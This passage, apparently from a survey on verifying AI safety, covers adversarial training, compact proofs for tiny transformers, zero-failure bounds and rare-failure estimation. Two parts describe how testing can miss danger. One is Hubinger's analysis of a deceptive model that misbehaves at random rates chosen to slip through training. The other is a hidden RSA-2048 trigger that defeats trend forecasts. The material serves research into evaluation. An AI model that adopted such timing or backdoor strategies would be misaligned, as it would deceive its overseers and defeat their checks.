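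Adversarial training did not remove the failures. The injuries the classifier missed became less obvious on average, and in the worst of ten sampled failures of the final classifier, the text only implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers, using different tricks from the contractors, could still find sentences with direct injuries that the classifier accepted. Christiano had predicted this weakness, since the search covered only what the attackers thought of.

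Their test could not distinguish the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, and three misses, the worst result, with a rate of 0.03% to 0.36%. They suggested calculating an upper limit on the failure rate with semidefinite relaxations, which researchers also use to certify norm balls. This would apply certification research directly to worst-case behaviour, but it would also need formal descriptions of the inputs and of injury.

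### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A network with few enough possible inputs can be checked by running it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much shorter a proof can be if people understand how the network works. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one single-head attention layer, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

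They wanted to prove statements of the form

average score over all inputs ≥ b,

where the score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Running a network on every input gives the exact average. Any shorter proof has to replace some of these runs with a worst-case argument, which lowers b.

They first worked out what the networks do. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The layer then copies the number it attends to. A number's position in the list makes almost no difference.

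This explanation makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues showed that a network of this kind is correct on an input if it is correct on certain simpler inputs. Each of these contains the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. For the list 5, 40, 12, 7, the simpler inputs contain 40, 7 and either 5 or 12. The proof therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. Because position hardly matters, the proof can assume the least favourable order.

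Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table of attention scores, which has a row and a column for each number, is almost the same in every row, so these proofs describe it with one simple pattern and assume the worst about the remainder.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
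| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two, with the simplest good approximation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding two worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter weakened the bound by 25 more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that, at a fixed proof length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely got tighter bounds. The bound therefore measures how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to test explanations of networks for accuracy and simplicity.

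These proofs cover every input, without a norm ball or sampling, but they only give a lower bound on an average. A bound of 95.3% leaves room for almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out catastrophe, a proof would have to reach b = 1 with a score that is 0 for every catastrophic output. Here even the exact accuracy is below 1, since a typical network gets about 13,000 inputs wrong.

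The method also has a problem similar to the one that weakens Lipschitz bounds in deep networks. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, each close to a simple pattern with a small error. If the proof assumes that these errors combine in the worst possible way, the estimated total is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound becomes useless. Multiplying the matrices out gives the true error but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that errors of this kind often have no short explanation. They suggest settling for typical-case arguments, which would no longer be proofs.

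Their networks have one attention layer and no other processing layers. The method needs a complete explanation of a network and a formal description of its inputs, and people have neither for a frontier model.

### What zero failures proves

Testers can bound a failure rate without understanding the network at all. Suppose they draw n independent inputs from some distribution, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

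(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 such trials, the limit is about 1%. To show that a model fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. For Ziegler and colleagues' classifier, each trial would have to be an injurious sentence. Only 2.4% of their samples were injurious, so showing a miss rate below one in a million would mean labelling more than 120 million samples.

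Nor is one in a million very low for a widely used system. A chatbot that handles a billion conversations could fail a thousand times and still be within the limit. Hubinger makes a similar calculation without a fixed confidence level. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, a model that behaved well for m training steps has a probability of

n / (m + n + 1)

of failing at least once in the next n steps. After a million good steps, this is 0.1% for the next thousand steps and 50% for the next million. So the test has to be much longer than the period of use.

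He also considers a deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment, so it misbehaves at random, hoping to do so only in deployment. If training and deployment each last a million steps, its best choice is to misbehave about 0.7 times per million steps on average. It then has an even chance of getting through training undetected and, if it does, an even chance of misbehaving in deployment. This is the best case for statistical testing, because the model cannot tell which steps are tests.

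The limit of 3/n applies only to the distribution the trials came from. If the model can tell that it is in a test, or its users behave differently from the testers, the calculation gives no information about deployment. Hubinger thinks that guaranteeing identical distributions would require that there be no detectable difference between testing and deployment. Even the date could be such a difference.

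A bound on the failure rate can still hold in a weaker form after a limited change of distribution. If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate rises at most k-fold. With a bound of one in a million and k = 1,000, the failure rate is at most 0.1%. But an attacker who writes a particular prompt may raise its probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 1, so k would be at least 10²⁰ and the bound would be useless.

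Randomized smoothing uses the same statistics, but its theorem about Gaussian noise extends the result from random noisy copies of an image to every image within the certified radius. Nobody has a comparable theorem for conversations, in which one sentence can change everything that follows. The closest method is erase-and-check, which extends a measured detection rate to every version of a prompt with a limited number of added tokens.

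Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) apply statistical certificates to conversations, bounding the probability that a model gives a harmful answer in a conversation sampled from a defined distribution. Suppose that testers sample 300 conversations and 30 lead to a harmful answer. The 95% interval for the true rate is then about 7% to 14%. The lower end shows that the model is dangerous on that distribution, so a developer cannot dismiss the harmful answers as the result of a few unlucky prompts. The upper end gives less assurance, because real attackers choose conversations that the distribution may almost never produce.

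Such a certificate also depends on the judge that decides which answers are harmful. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers at random, zero detections in n trials limits the rate of harmful answers to about 3.3/n instead of 3/n. If the judge always misses one kind of harm, the trials give no limit on that kind, however many the testers run.

### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling can estimate a rate that is too low to measure by ordinary testing. Suppose that a model gives a harmful output only when the input starts with one particular pair of tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000. If inputs are random, this happens about once in a billion trials. A tester who knows the pair can use it in half of the trials. To correct for using the pair so often, the tester counts each harmful output as two billionths of a failure. After a few dozen trials, the average will be close to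 one in a billion.

In practice, the tester has to search for such inputs, and the estimate includes only those the search finds. If a thousand other pairs also cause the harmful output, the tester will almost never see them, and the estimate will be about a thousand times too low. Nothing in the data would show this. The 3/n limit for ordinary sampling avoids this problem because it holds whatever causes the failures.

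Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output, using small transformers and inputs from a formally defined distribution. One was importance sampling. The other fits a probability distribution to a model's activations and extrapolates it to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling. Developers could train a model to lower such an estimate, which would be a version of Hubinger's penalty. But training might also lower the estimate by making failures harder for the method to find, as happened when early image defences hid the gradient from attackers.

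Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave over far more queries than its developers can test. They consider the probability that each query produces a given harmful behaviour, which may be tiny. For a particular harmful text, a developer can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for the text to appear. The largest probability across queries rises regularly as the number of queries grows, so developers can extend the trend from a small test to a larger number of users.

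Suppose that one query in a thousand has at least a one in a hundred million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that queries ten times as rare have a chance a hundred times as high. A test with a thousand queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But a million queries would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in a hundred attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

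The forecast assumes that the rarest queries follow the same trend as the ones in the test. This is reasonable if harmful answers become gradually more likely as requests become more persuasive. The assumption fails for a model with a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, because the probability of a harmful answer jumps from almost zero to almost one on inputs that no test contains. A developer who saw a smooth trend in the test would have no warning of this.
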